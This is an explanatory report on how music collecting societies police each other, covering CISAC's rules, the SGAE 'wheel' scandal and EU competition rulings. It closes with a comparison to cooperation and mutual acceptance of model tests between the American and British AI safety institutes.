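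The Global Repertoire Database collapsed in July 2014. Music Ally's *PRS disappointed at Global Repertoire Database collapse* (2014) reported that £8 million had already been invested and named six societies that had withdrawn future funding, including SACEM, the American society ASCAP and PRS. But PRS said that it was disappointed and still believed in a single point of registration.

The trade magazine Music Week said the societies stopped paying because of a quarrel between them over funding. Music Ally pointed out that several rival projects were already under way. Pierre Mossiat, who runs an independent publisher, said in RightsTech's *Independent publishers fight against market concentration* that the project was probably too fast and too expensive for the societies.

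Cost alone does not seem a sufficient explanation. Collecting societies handle billions of euros a year, so £8 million was a small sum for them, although running the database would have cost more. Rivalry probably mattered too, because a society that had already paid for a good database had less to gain from a common one and would have been helping to fund a service its competitors could use. Streaming services and publishers also stood to benefit, so the parties could disagree about who should pay. CIS-Net avoids some of these problems because each society can keep its own database and still share the contents.

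No single system replaced the GRD. PRS, GEMA and STIM formed a partnership to process online music together, and their joint company, ICE, now also handles conflicting claims for PRS. Music Week reported that the chairman of a British association of digital retailers welcomed the partnership but warned the societies not to treat this "intermediate goal" as an excuse to avoid the larger one. Meanwhile, large publishers such as Sony/ATV put their own catalogues online.

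CISAC has kept improving the older tools. In 2020 it upgraded the ISWC system to assign codes centrally and prevent duplicates. PRS for Music promises publishers a code for a new song within 24 hours in *Are you using the rapid ISWC allocation service?* CISAC is also rebuilding CIS-Net to reduce duplicate entries and improve the data. By May 2026 it had put the first stage of the new network into service, and it expected to finish in 2027.

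Progress in matching is harder to see. In 2011 Nuttall reported that many societies matched 80 to 90% of works automatically, and some matched more. PRS's rate in 2025 was about 90%. The comparison is rough, and streaming has given the societies far more data to process, so even keeping the rate constant may have taken a lot of work.

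## Who checks the societies, how are disputes settled, and where did trust break down?

A society can have the data it needs to pay the right people and still divide the money unfairly. Its foreign counterparts would have trouble noticing, because they see little more than the amount that reaches them. CISAC therefore sets common rules for how its members operate, and its staff check every year whether the members follow them.

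These checks did not prevent a scandal at the Spanish society SGAE, which CISAC expelled in 2019 and readmitted almost two years later. Societies in India and Greece also lost the trust of the people they worked for, with different results.

### The rules and the yearly check

CISAC's *Professional Rules* describes the rules as binding principles that cover governance, finance, technical work and other areas. CISAC settled on the idea in 2006 and introduced rules for music and the visual arts in June 2008, then for drama, literature and film a year later. Committees and councils of creators discussed each rule before the General Assembly, where the members vote, approved it. The societies therefore answer to rules they chose themselves, which makes the rules easier to accept but also lets a majority keep them lenient.

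Some of the rules go further than the model contract. For instance, a society must let its members leave and must keep a fair balance between creators and publishers on the body that supervises its management. If it collects more than €10 million, it should aim to pay its sister societies (the foreign societies with which it has agreements) every quarter rather than once a year. The General Assembly adopted the principle of quarterly payment in June 2012, according to IMRO's *Raising Global Standards for Authors' Societies*, but it is still only a target.

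CISAC's yearly check starts in September, when its staff review how each society is doing. They notify societies of any breaches in October and November, then follow up on the replies over the winter. In February they ask every society for documents, due in May, including audited accounts, a list of sister societies and a signed statement that the society complies with the Professional Rules. Members then vote online on any changes of membership, and CISAC publishes the results at the General Assembly.

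The staff do not look into everything each year. CISAC divides the societies' obligations into those its staff monitor routinely and those that reach them only when somebody complains or CISAC carries out a review:

| Subject | What staff check every year | What a complaint or review may bring to light |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Income, administrative deductions, payments to members and sister societies, undistributed money | Unfair distribution, late payment of sister societies |
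| Data | Date of the last update, number of works submitted | Wrong or outdated entries |
| Governance | Whether the society has sent in its accounts and any new statutes | Discrimination, weak supervision of management |
| Licensing | Whether the society has legal authority to operate | Failure to license some uses, unequal treatment of users |

CISAC's staff can check most of the middle column from Paris using documents, but for the last column they need someone who knows the local market or has lost money in it. The signed statement of compliance doesn't help much with the last column, because a society that treats foreigners badly can sign it too.

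The financial figures can still help identify problems. If a society collects €50 million a year and holds €40 million it has not paid out, something is probably wrong. But a society that promptly pays the wrong people will look healthy by this measure. If PRS missed ten plays of a French song, as in the earlier example, it would still distribute the same total.

AI safety institutes would face much the same difficulty. A Canadian institute could easily check that its British counterpart had published a report with all the agreed headings, but it would find it much harder to check how much effort the British testers had put into elicitation.

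CISAC is developing confidential peer notices as a way for societies to raise concerns about each other, and expects the General Assembly to adopt them in 2027. The notices could help a small society that does not want to accuse a large one openly, particularly if the large one collects much of the foreign income of the small society's members. But the accused society could find a notice hard to answer if it doesn't know who complained or about which payments.

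CISAC's scrutiny is also limited, because a company can appear in the same systems as SACEM without having gone through the same assessment. Since 2020 CISAC has been opening its databases and other tools to certain rights management companies that do not qualify as members, such as Soundreef in Britain and Unison in Spain. CISAC's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) explains that these companies become clients. A client must have an agreement with at least one full member and obey most of the binding resolutions, but CISAC does not assess the quality of its work. CISAC tells members to do their own checks before signing anything with a client, and says that client status is not an endorsement.

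### How societies settle a dispute

If SACEM suspected PRS of undercounting French songs, it would normally first ask PRS to correct the payment, which is usually the cheapest way to fix an honest mistake.

If PRS refuses, SACEM can complain to CISAC under Articles 24–28 of the Professional Rules. Articles 29–31 cover requests from third parties. CISAC can also carry out a compliance review under Articles 32–35, which can cover matters that its yearly check leaves out, such as how PRS samples the music in bars.

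A review might lead PRS to change its methods, but SACEM may also want the missing money. The two societies can take that claim to a mediator or an arbitrator. The World Intellectual Property Organization's Arbitration and Mediation Center, which has offices in Geneva and Singapore, handles such disputes. Toscano, in *Have you considered WIPO’s alternative dispute resolution services for collective management-related disputes?*, explains how the two procedures differ. A mediator helps the parties reach a settlement but cannot impose one, and either party can withdraw. Any settlement they reach has the force of a contract. An arbitrator makes a final decision that binds both parties and that courts in other countries can enforce. Parties who choose arbitration normally give up the right to go to court.

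SACEM cannot take PRS to arbitration unless PRS has agreed to it. The simplest solution is for the societies to include a dispute clause in their reciprocal agreement while they are still on good terms. Without one, SACEM has to persuade PRS to accept mediation or arbitration after the dispute has started, or else sue. It can file a request for mediation on its own, at no charge, but the case ends if PRS refuses or doesn't reply.

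A case described by WIPO shows why such a clause is useful. An American collecting society appointed a European organisation as its exclusive agent to collect levies in one country. Three years later the society ended the contract, alleging that the agent lacked official accreditation. The agent claimed damages and lost profits. Their contract provided for mediation and, if that failed, arbitration, so the agent could start proceedings without first arguing about where to hold them.

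WIPO has also handled a dispute between two European societies over a reciprocal agreement. In another case, members of one society had claimed shares in the same work that added up to more than 100%, like the rival claims to "Demain" described earlier.

WIPO presents confidentiality as an advantage of its procedures, and it probably is for two societies that have to keep working together. But other societies with the same problem may never hear about the dispute. If SACEM won a confidential arbitration against PRS over undercounting, GEMA might keep accepting payments based on the same faulty counts.

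A lawsuit is slower and usually public, but the judgment can affect many people besides the two parties. The dispute between two Irish societies over American performers, for example, changed who gets paid for recorded music across the EU.

### What CISAC can do to a society

Under CISAC's statutes, a society that owes more than a year's fees automatically loses its right to vote and take part in the General Assembly. The Board can suspend the rights of a society that fails to submit its financial statements or declaration of compliance. The heavier sanctions are a warning, censure, a fine, temporary expulsion and permanent expulsion. The Board recommends these and the General Assembly decides. CISAC can also downgrade a full member to a provisional one.

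In serious cases, the other societies decide whether to punish the accused society. They understand the business, and many of them have a direct interest in honest accounts because the accused society collects money for their members. But they can also be cautious about punishing it, because they need it to keep paying them while they decide.

### How "the wheel" took money from other songwriters

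SGAE, a founding member of CISAC, was long a leader among the Spanish-speaking societies. Its troubles centred on a scheme known in Spain as *la rueda*, "the wheel".

Some Spanish television stations own music publishers. The stations also pay SGAE a set annual fee for the music they broadcast, according to Torial's *CISAC Expels Spanish Rights Society SGAE After Complaints Of 'Unfair Practices'*. In the scheme called the wheel, broadcasters used music they owned as background in late-night programmes that few people watched. The station's publisher shared the resulting royalties with the people registered as composers.

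An invented example shows where the money came from. A station pays SGAE €1 million a year and broadcasts 100,000 minutes of music during the day and evening. If SGAE gives every minute the same value, each earns €10. The station then adds another 100,000 minutes at night, all from its own publisher's catalogue. Its fee stays the same, so each minute now earns €5. The songwriters and publishers whose music people hear receive €500,000 instead of €1 million. The other €500,000 goes to the night-time music. If the station's publisher takes half of that, the station gets back a quarter of its fee.

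According to police documents described in the Torial report, the participants registered pieces by Mozart, Vivaldi and others whose copyright had expired long ago. To avoid detection, they used the names of their mothers, children and pets as well as their own.

Music Business Worldwide's *Music publishers warn Spanish society they'll dump it* says the scheme is believed to have paid out millions of euros. The International Confederation of Music Publishers (ICMP) said the scheme harmed all foreign authors and most Spanish ones.

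The duty of equal treatment could not protect foreign authors from this. SGAE could pay the same rate for a minute of French music as for a minute of Spanish music, and the wheel would still lower the rate for both. CISAC's yearly figures would not necessarily have revealed it either, because improper payments still count as money distributed.

### From the police raid to the expulsion

Spanish police raided SGAE's headquarters in Madrid in June 2017 and arrested 18 people. By early 2018 CISAC was also investigating. The trade journalist Legrand (2019) reports in *CISAC votes the temporary expulsion of Spain's SGAE* that ICMP filed an official complaint with CISAC that March.

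The publishers were angry about more than the wheel. SGAE had removed Warner/Chappell, peermusic and EMI Songs from its board, saying they had exceeded their term limits, which the publishers disputed. They wanted their seats back as well as fairer payments, so they were not disinterested witnesses. But large publishers were well placed to notice and report problems because they had representatives in Spain and valuable catalogues to protect there, whereas a society such as PRS mostly saw what SGAE sent it.

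CISAC gave SGAE a 60-page report in April 2018, with 17 recommendations for changing its governance, its statutes and the way it distributed royalties. The report found conflicts of interest and an "inequitable distribution of royalties". CISAC also told SGAE to take the publishers back onto its board immediately.

Little changed. In June 2018, ICMP accused SGAE of returning to the wheel by rejecting the binding decision of a WIPO arbitration panel. If that is right, it shows a limit of arbitration, since the winner can ask a court to enforce a decision but the loser may carry on in the meantime. ICMP also complained that the other collecting societies were not taking firm action, and said its members might look for other ways to license their music in Spain.

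Unison, a rival society, had opened in Spain in 2017 after changes in EU law made competition easier. Complete Music Update (2024) reports that SGAE's troubles made a move to Unison attractive to many Spanish writers and publishers. *CISAC expels rogue Spanish society SGAE* (Cooke, 2019) describes how international publishers also began exploring alternatives to SGAE, especially for their British and American songs. This was probably a more immediate threat to SGAE than anything CISAC could do, because SGAE's licences would have been worth much less without those songs.

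On December 4, 2018, CISAC's Board opened a sanction procedure against SGAE, citing a "failure to remedy" breaches of CISAC's rules, according to IQ Magazine's *CISAC readies sanctions against SGAE*. That month SGAE replaced its president, José Miguel Fernández Sastrón, with José Ángel Hevia. Pilar Jurado succeeded Hevia three months later and proposed many of the reforms that CISAC wanted, but SGAE's members still had to approve them. Early in 2019, the Spanish government also stopped SGAE from paying out more than €2.5 million in royalty advances.

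CISAC's members met in Tokyo on May 30, 2019 and voted by a 90% majority to expel SGAE for a year. CISAC (2019) welcomed Jurado's proposals but wanted to see them approved and put into practice. The Board could lift the sanction at any time if SGAE made enough progress. SGAE called the decision "a vote of confidence" in its planned reforms.

The expulsion came almost two years after the police raid and thirteen months after CISAC's report, which is slow if foreign songwriters were losing money throughout. But CISAC could hardly expel a founding member on the strength of arrests alone, and it first had to give SGAE a chance to carry out the recommendations. The delay is harder to defend after the summer of 2018, when SGAE had the report and the publishers were saying publicly that it had gone back to the wheel.

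### Did the payments stop?

Expulsion ended SGAE's membership of CISAC but not its contracts with other societies, because CISAC is not a party to the agreement between, say, SGAE and SACEM.

Those agreements seem to have continued. SGAE's annual management report, *Informe de Gestión 2021* (2022), records €28.2 million in income from abroad in 2020, when SGAE was outside CISAC for the whole year. In 2021 SGAE received €22.3 million, mostly for music and other works used in 2020. It blamed the fall mainly on the pandemic. At the end of 2021 it had 311 representation agreements with 173 societies, only four of them signed that year.

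SAYCO in Colombia and SCD in Chile suspended their payments to SGAE in 2019, the year CISAC expelled it, and were still catching up in 2021. SGAE attributes this to technical problems, though the timing could suggest retaliation. Similar problems delayed money from Mexico and Italy at the end of 2021, after SGAE had rejoined. The Cuban society had not paid since 2014, citing obstacles to sending foreign currency abroad. Missed payments seem to be fairly ordinary, whatever a society's standing in CISAC.

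These figures cover money coming into Spain. They don't show whether foreign songwriters received what they should have for music played on Spanish television, which was the original complaint.

Societies around the world had a good reason to keep their reciprocal agreements with SGAE. CISAC pointed out just after the expulsion that they depended on these agreements to get their members paid in Spain. If SACEM had ended its agreement in protest, composers in both countries would have lost income, including Spanish composers who had nothing to do with the wheel. SGAE's managers would have lost less. Foreign money made up less than a tenth of SGAE's income in 2021, although losing the right to license French songs would have hurt it more.

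Expulsion meant that SGAE lost its say in the organisation that writes the rules, and CISAC left Spain out of its worldwide figures for 2019 (CISAC, 2020). Mostly, though, the sanction was a public statement that SGAE could not be trusted. That mattered to Spanish songwriters, publishers and politicians, who could put pressure on SGAE in ways that a society in Paris or London could not.

### How SGAE got back in

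The expulsion did not immediately lead SGAE to change its statutes. On June 24, 2019, less than a month after the vote in Tokyo, SGAE's members voted on new ones. *Deadlock at SGAE as general assembly fails to vote* (Legrand, 2019) reports that 62.8% were in favour, which was not enough to pass them.

SGAE approved new statutes at the second attempt, on January 30, 2020, with 85.19% in favour, according to Legrand (2020). By then SGAE also had to comply with a new Spanish law on intellectual property, so the reform was not due to CISAC alone. CISAC considered the new statutes insufficient and asked for further reforms. The expulsion, originally set for one year, lasted more than 21 months.

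CISAC's Board readmitted SGAE on March 10, 2021. By then SGAE had held new elections, restored the publishers' representation and adopted a code of conduct on conflicts of interest. *SGAE gets re-admitted to CISAC after implementing transformative reforms* (Legrand, 2021) also mentions a supervisory commission and votes for all members.

Two of the changes dealt directly with the wheel. SGAE capped royalties for night-time music at 20%, in line with Spanish law, and began developing technology to deal with music that viewers could not hear. If the cap applies to the station's whole fee, the night-time music in the earlier example could earn no more than €200,000, and the other songwriters would get at least €800,000. The wheel would still be profitable, but much less so. SGAE can apply a cap without proving that anyone cheated, but the cap could also underpay an honest composer whose music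 belongs in a late-night film.

SGAE had already broken many promises, so CISAC sensibly reviewed changes in its practices as well as its statutes before readmitting it. The Spanish Ministry of Culture closed a formal warning, open since 2018, a little later, in July 2021. SGAE's president, Antonio Onetti, thanked CISAC for its help, but wrote in the society's annual report that SGAE had recovered a position that nobody should ever have questioned. That claim is surprising after a police raid, 18 arrests and four presidents in two years. In the month that SGAE rejoined CISAC, Legrand (2021) wrote that SGAE's management and board had resisted change for many years.

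Spain's competition authority fined SGAE both before and after CISAC readmitted it. The earlier fine, of €2.95 million, came the day after the expulsion but was for a different fault. According to CNMC (2019), SGAE made authors hand over the management of all their rights, and sold permissions for music and audiovisual works only as a package. The second fine came in June 2024, three years after SGAE rejoined CISAC. CNMC (2024) objected to fees that broadcasters had to pay for having SGAE's repertoire available, and to the way SGAE presented that repertoire as universal. With such a fee, a station that plays more of Unison's music and less of SGAE's still pays SGAE the same amount. CISAC membership is evidence that a society meets CISAC's rules, but those rules do not cover everything a songwriter or broadcaster might care about.

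### India and Greece

CISAC had already expelled the Indian society IPRS in 2016, and it announced the society's readmission in a January 2019 news release. Indian songwriters had accused the music companies that dominated IPRS of keeping money that belonged to writers, so here too the complaints came from people who were losing income.

CISAC helped IPRS rewrite its statutes and distribution rules during a two-year reform programme. By 2019 CISAC was describing IPRS as one of the fastest-growing societies in the world, and CISAC's director general, Gadi Oron, held it up as an example for SGAE. In May 2022, CISAC reported that IPRS's income had passed 3 billion rupees for the first time.

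CISAC likes to tell this story, since it did much of the work. The growth in income is real, but India's music market was also growing, and higher collections do not prove that IPRS now divides the money fairly. A better sign is that CISAC helped change the distribution rules, when it would have been easier to ask for a new chairman and a written promise.

CISAC could reform the societies in India and Spain, but the Greek society AEPI did not survive. AEPI was a private company that licensed most of the music in Greece. The Greek authorities ordered an audit, which revealed serious financial problems at the company, and the Ministry of Culture withdrew its licence in 2018.

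A government can close a society in this way, whereas CISAC can only expel it. Greek bars and radio stations still owed fees for the music they played, so the state copyright organisation set up a temporary service to collect them until other societies could take over. Replacing AEPI removed its management but did not by itself pay songwriters what AEPI already owed them. Foreign societies also needed a new partner in Greece, and had to decide whether to trust an office with no record of paying royalties.

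## What happened when competition authorities examined the agreements?

When Greece withdrew AEPI's licence, most Greek bars had no other society to go to. Reciprocal agreements tend to create this situation because each society licenses music only in its own territory. A café in Lyon that finds SACEM too expensive cannot buy the same licence from GEMA, so it must either pay SACEM or stop playing the music.

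Authors have a little more choice. A French composer can now join PRS instead of SACEM, but PRS would still rely on SACEM to collect her royalties in France, and SACEM would still deduct its costs from them. Without a competitor, SACEM has less reason to keep those costs down.

EU competition law forbids businesses from agreeing to restrict competition. It also forbids a dominant business from abusing its position, though being the only supplier is not an offence in itself. *Collective Management in the European Union* (Guibault and van Gompel, 2010) explains that both rules apply to collecting societies, even those that make no profit.

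### The French discotheques

Complaints from French discotheque owners reached the European Court of Justice in two 1989 cases, *Tournier* and *Lucazeau*. The owners mostly played British and American dance music, but SACEM charged them for the world repertoire, at rates they considered excessive. They had tried and failed to buy licences directly from foreign societies.

The court accepted reciprocal agreements in principle, because they spare each society the expense of building its own network abroad. It would have objected to an agreement among the societies to turn foreign customers away. They all did turn them away, but this was not enough to prove an agreement if there was another explanation. PRS, for example, would have had to organise its own monitoring of French discotheques, which was a good reason to refuse them whatever other societies did. The court left it to the French courts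 to decide whether the societies had colluded.

The owners had also asked SACEM for a cheaper licence covering only the music they played. The court said SACEM could refuse unless a partial licence would protect authors just as well without raising the cost of managing contracts and monitoring use.

The court was stricter on prices. A society that charges appreciably more than its counterparts in other member states must justify the difference with objective and relevant factors. Although the discotheques could not choose another society, they could compare SACEM's prices with foreign ones and demand an explanation.

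### The 2008 decision

The reasoning in *Tournier* depended on someone having to visit the discotheques, and licensing music on the internet does not obviously require such visits. In 2000 the broadcaster RTL complained to the European Commission that a CISAC member had refused it a licence for the whole European Community. In 2003 Music Choice, a British online music provider, complained about CISAC's model contract. Without a licence for several countries, such companies had to negotiate with 24 separate societies (Angelopoulos, 2008, *Collecting Society Practices that Limit the Freedom of Music Authors and Users*).

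CISAC and 18 societies offered changes in 2007, but the Commission considered them inadequate. On July 16, 2008, it ruled against 24 societies in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The decision covered the internet, satellite and cable, but not bars or concerts. The Commission found that all 24 had restricted which authors could join them and had colluded to confine their licences to national territories, and that 17 had given each other exclusive rights. It imposed no fines but gave the societies 120 days to review their territories in pairs.

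CISAC (2008) replied that the complaints about membership and exclusivity were long out of date. It was much more worried about the ruling on territories, which it said would cause a "catastrophic fragmentation of repertoire".

The Commission objected to all 24 societies choosing national borders, but not to any two of them doing so. The societies formed 276 pairs and differed considerably in efficiency and costs. The Commission thought that some of them, acting independently, would have asked an efficient foreign society to license their music over a wider area.

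The societies feared that they would undercut each other to win customers, pushing down authors' royalties. The Commission answered that each society could protect its authors by charging the others a wholesale price. For example, SACEM could demand €100 for a certain use of its repertoire, and GEMA and PRS could compete over whether to add €10 or €15 for their own services without changing the amount French authors received.

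### The dispute over local monitoring

CISAC and most of the societies challenged the decision at the EU's General Court. They argued mainly that somebody has to look for people who use music without a licence, and that a local society does this best.

Suppose a web radio station in Lyon plays music without permission. SACEM's staff find it and tell it to get a licence. If GEMA can also license the world repertoire for France, the station may go to GEMA, which spent nothing on the search and can therefore charge less. SACEM would then earn nothing from its search. After a few such cases it might stop looking, and authors in every country would lose money.

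The Commission replied that its decision concerned only lawful uses, and that a society could monitor these from anywhere. Each song has an electronic identity and each computer has an internet address, so an online service can report exactly what it plays and to whom. A society that needed somebody on the spot to inspect a company's books or take it to court could hire the local society. The Commission also pointed out that the existing system did not require a society to be close to the customer, since a French company that wanted to use music in Germany had to get its licence from GEMA.

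The General Court of the European Union found gaps in each of these replies:

| The Commission's argument | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| Societies can monitor online use remotely | This works for customers who have a licence and report what they play, but does not explain who would find the others |
| The local society can do the work that needs a local presence | The Commission did not explain why a society would help a competitor |
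| The local society has a duty to protect authors | It owes this duty to its own members, and perhaps not to those of foreign societies |
| It needs a reputation for catching unlicensed users, or its members will leave | If it cannot recover the cost of catching them, its members' royalties fall, which also gives them a reason to leave |

The court noted that, under the existing system, SACEM has good reasons to help GEMA pursue a French company that breaks the terms of a German licence. SACEM cannot sell that licence itself, so GEMA is not a competitor, and the company may be using songs by SACEM's own members.

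The societies had identified a real problem, but it may have a solution that leaves room for competition. GEMA could pay SACEM a finder's fee for every unlicensed station that SACEM discovers and GEMA then signs up. They would have to agree on the amount and on who found whom, which could be difficult for rivals. The Commission had not worked out such an arrangement, however, and it was the Commission that had to prove its case. (AI safety institutes have a milder version of this problem. An institute that pays for a thorough test may get nothing in return when nine others use the results, but it doesn't lose the results by sharing them.)

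### What the court decided

On April 12, 2013, the court annulled the finding of collusion over territories for CISAC and 20 of the societies. The Commission had admitted at a hearing that it had no emails, letters or minutes to prove the collusion. The court found this striking, because the Commission had threatened fines and had said that some societies wanted to give up the territorial limits. Those societies could have reduced their risk of a fine by handing over evidence against the others, but none did.

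Because the Commission had no documents proving collusion, it had to show that collusion was the only plausible explanation for what the societies did. It had not ruled out that they acted out of concern about unlicensed use, so its finding of collusion was overturned. The bans on the membership and exclusivity clauses remained in force.

The court's press release, *The General Court partially annuls the Commission decision finding anti-competitive conduct* (2013), lists the outcome for each society. The Swedish society, STIM, lost because it had raised the lack of proof too late. SGAE missed the deadline for suing, and the Belgian and Dutch societies did not sue. The finding therefore still applied to four societies, although the Commission had failed to prove that the other 20 had colluded with them.

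CISAC called the judgment a major victory, and its legal director said the court had recognised valid reasons for having one society per territory. This goes further than the judgment. The court said that the need for local monitoring could plausibly explain the societies' behaviour. It did not say that online licensing requires a local presence, or that national territories are good for authors or users. It also did not decide whether competition would drive down royalties, or whether an agreement on territories would have been illegal if the Commission had proved one. The copyright scholar Quintais seems right to read the judgment, in *The Empire Strikes Back*, as mostly a criticism of how the Commission gathered its evidence.

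### Attempts at a licence for several countries

The societies had already tried other ways to license online music. Under the Santiago Agreement, a society could license the repertoires of all the participating societies for all their territories, but only to customers based in its own country. A French website could license all these repertoires from SACEM, but could not go to PRS for a better deal.

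The Commission objected to the restriction on customers because it wanted societies to compete for them. None of the societies renewed the agreement when it expired at the end of 2004, and they went back to licensing one country at a time. The French website therefore lost its single licence and still had no choice of supplier.

An agreement on simulcasting fared better. Simulcasting means sending a radio or television programme over the internet at the same time as the ordinary broadcast. The International Federation of the Phonographic Industry (IFPI), a record companies' association, notified the Commission of the agreement in November 2000 on behalf of record producers' societies. This agreement too at first required stations to use the society in their own country. The societies dropped this rule in 2001 for stations in the European Economic Area, which could then use any participating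 society there. The French and Spanish societies did not take part.

There was still little competition on price. The *Commission Decision of 8 October 2002* (2003) explains that the participating societies based the fee on the rates of every country where people could listen. Suppose a Dutch station owed €600 for its listeners at home and €1,000 for those in Germany. It would owe €1,600 whichever society it chose. The Commission accepted this because the societies would not have pooled their repertoires without some assurance about royalties. But it had the societies state their administration fee separately, so that stations could see which society charged least. It approved the agreement until the end of 2004.

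The Commission later cited the simulcasting agreement as proof that societies could operate without a local presence. The General Court was not persuaded, because the agreement covered record producers' rights and the Commission had not shown that songwriters' rights would work the same way.

The Nordic and Baltic societies offered customers a single online licence for eight countries, from Iceland to Lithuania. The Commission first said the arrangement covered both performing rights and mechanical rights, which are the rights to make copies of a song. It later told the court that the arrangement covered only mechanical rights, and that for performing rights the society a customer approached simply bundled national licences. The court concluded that the Commission had not studied the model properly. A bundle is still convenient for the customer, and each society keeps control of its own territory.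 The Nordic and Baltic societies saw the model as evidence that local societies were essential for detecting abuse.

### The publishers withdraw

In October 2005 the Commission recommended letting authors and publishers choose one society to manage their online rights throughout the EU, instead of improving the reciprocal agreements. The recommendation was not binding, but large publishers acted on it. They withdrew their online rights from most national societies and gave them to a few partners.

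GEMA and PRS set up a joint venture called CELAS in January 2006 to license EMI's British and American songs across Europe. Warner/Chappell chose GEMA, STIM and the British societies, and Universal chose SACEM. The remaining societies lost some of their most popular songs but still had many of the same costs. Guibault and van Gompel warned that this could leave less money for local authors. The European Parliament had similar concerns and objected that the Commission had acted without properly consulting it.

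The new licences were also legally uncertain. CELAS handled only the mechanical rights in EMI's songs, so customers needed a separate licence for the performing rights. In June 2009 a Munich court ruled that German law did not allow EMI to split its online rights in this way. CELAS therefore could not stop MyVideo, a video website, from copying EMI's songs for online use in Germany.

On July 21, 2008, five days after the Commission's decision, the Dutch society Buma announced a single licence that let the online music shop Beatport sell the whole world repertoire across Europe. Beatport would pay the usual rate in each country, so authors would not lose money. But PRS and GEMA had given Buma the right to license their music only in the Netherlands, and both went to court. By the end of August, a Dutch judge had barred Buma from licensing PRS's repertoire outside the Netherlands, and a German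 court had barred it from licensing GEMA's in Germany.

Buma had argued that the Commission's decision freed it from the territorial limits. The Dutch judge pointed out that the Commission had condemned only collusion over the limits, not the limits themselves. Two years after the Commission's decision, Guibault and van Gompel wrote that collective management in Europe was in a "state of chaos".

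### Did licensing become simpler?

Under the old system, an online music service needed one licence per country, and each covered almost all music. Under the new system, it could get a popular catalogue for all of Europe in one deal, but it had to find out who controlled each catalogue and make a separate deal for it. It still needed licences from national societies for much of the remaining music.

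The market has since become more orderly. By 2021, almost every repertoire managed by a society in the European Economic Area could be licensed for several countries at once, according to the Commission's *Report on the application of Directive 2014/26/EU on collective management of copyright* (2021). Some licensing bodies had formed hubs, where a service could negotiate for several repertoires together. The report drew on a large market survey by Bulayenko, van Gompel and colleagues (2021), *Study on Emerging Issues on Collective Licensing Practices in the Digital Environment*.

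Yet the European Commission also found that the market was still complex and fragmented, and that the overall cost of running a music service appeared to have risen. It blamed new licensing bodies, the withdrawal of rights from societies, and repertoires still offered one country at a time. It found no evidence that the cost of licensing had reduced the variety of music online.

CISAC was therefore right to expect fragmentation, though "catastrophic" was too strong. It was wrong to blame only the 2008 decision, since CELAS was more than two years old by then. A music service can now license more music across borders than before, but the single EU-wide licence for all music that RTL asked for in 2000 has not become the norm.

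### What the 2014 directive requires

The European Parliament and Council adopted common rules for collecting societies in *Directive 2014/26/EU* (2014). Several resemble clauses in CISAC's model contract, but national authorities can now also sanction a society that breaks the rules.

Much like the model contract, Article 14 of the directive forbids a society from discriminating against authors it represents on behalf of a foreign society.

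Article 15 is stricter than the model contract on deductions. A society may take its management fee, but needs the other society's express consent for any other deduction. GEMA can no longer make the social and cultural deduction from a French composer's money unless SACEM agrees. This may change little if SACEM has already signed a contract that allows the deduction, but it strengthens SACEM's position when the contract comes up for renewal.

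A society must pay its foreign counterpart within nine months of the end of the financial year in which it collected the money, and the counterpart then has six months to pay its members. If a German station paid GEMA in January for a French song, GEMA could wait until September of the following year to pay SACEM, and the composer might not receive the money until the March after that, about 26 months after the station paid. Societies may take even longer if they have an objective reason, such as missing data.

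Many societies struggle even with this. Fewer than half of those surveyed for the Commission's 2021 report said they had paid out more than 90% of what they owed authors within nine months. The societies blamed delays on late reports from users and difficulties in identifying authors and getting documents from abroad. Paying foreign authors through other societies caused further delays. Authors still seemed fairly satisfied with the timing, perhaps because they were used to waiting.

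Societies must also tell each other, at least once a year, how much they collected for each other's members, what they deducted and which licences they granted or refused. Most societies surveyed said they received all or most of the information they needed about income and deductions, but only half said the same about licensing or relevant decisions by the other society's general assembly.

The directive also tries to protect small societies from being left out of online licensing. Under Article 30, a society that does not offer licences covering several countries can ask another society to license its repertoire. If the other society already offers such licences for someone else's repertoire, it must agree and treat the small society's songs like its own. Without this rule, a large society could take only the most popular catalogues. If a society neither offers these licences nor finds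 another society to do so, its members can withdraw their online rights for multi-country licensing and leave their other rights with the society. Few members do this, and most of those who do are publishers.

Each member state must provide an independent procedure, outside the courts, for disputes over online licences for several countries. Authors, music services and other societies can use it against a society. Of 19 national authorities that had such a procedure and answered the survey, only three said anybody had used it. This could mean there were few serious disputes, but the licensing bodies and music services consulted saw plenty of room for improvement.

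National authorities made little use of their powers across borders either. Only two of 22 had told a counterpart abroad that a licensing body there might be breaking the rules on online licences for several countries. Most of those interviewed wanted more cooperation.

Only five member states met the April 2016 deadline for putting the directive into national law, but the Commission concluded in 2021 that it had had a positive effect and did not need revising. In September 2026 the Commission opened a new consultation on copyright, which covers AI, the piracy of live events, scientific research and the payments to performers at issue in the RAAP ruling. The four subjects listed in The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) do not include relations between collecting societies.

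## What do AI safety institutes accept from each other today, and what does the law allow?

Agreements between AI safety institutes mostly record what governments intend to do together, and a government that changes its mind can stop. They are much looser than a reciprocal agreement between two collecting societies, which is a contract that either side can enforce in court.

No public agreement commits an AI safety institute to accept another's evaluation, though the institutes exchange a good deal of information and sometimes test a model jointly.

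### The American and British institutes

In 2024 the United States and Britain signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the two countries' AI safety institutes planned to share information about AI models' capabilities and risks, work towards a common approach to testing, and explore staff exchanges. They also intended to carry out at least one joint test on a model already open to the public. The announcement does not mention either institute accepting the other's results.

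The institutes soon went further than this plan. In late 2024 they tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before the companies released them. Each institute ran its own tests, and they published the results together. In July 2026 they worked together again on the Chinese model Kimi K3. Both institutes took part each time, so neither had to rely on a finding it had not helped produce.

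The two ministers who signed the memorandum have left office, and both institutes have new names and somewhat different priorities. Neither government appears to have ended the memorandum, and the Kimi K3 test suggests that the staff still work well together. But in September 2026 the White House showed that the partnership guarantees little.

The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the American government had tested them, Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. An official told Politico that the policy aimed to make sure American systems were secure first, and that it applied "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British institute. This was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model, according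 to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

The White House then reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an October 11 Telegraph report that developers could again give the British institute early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) puts the interruption at 17 days and concludes that the institute can no longer take its access for granted.

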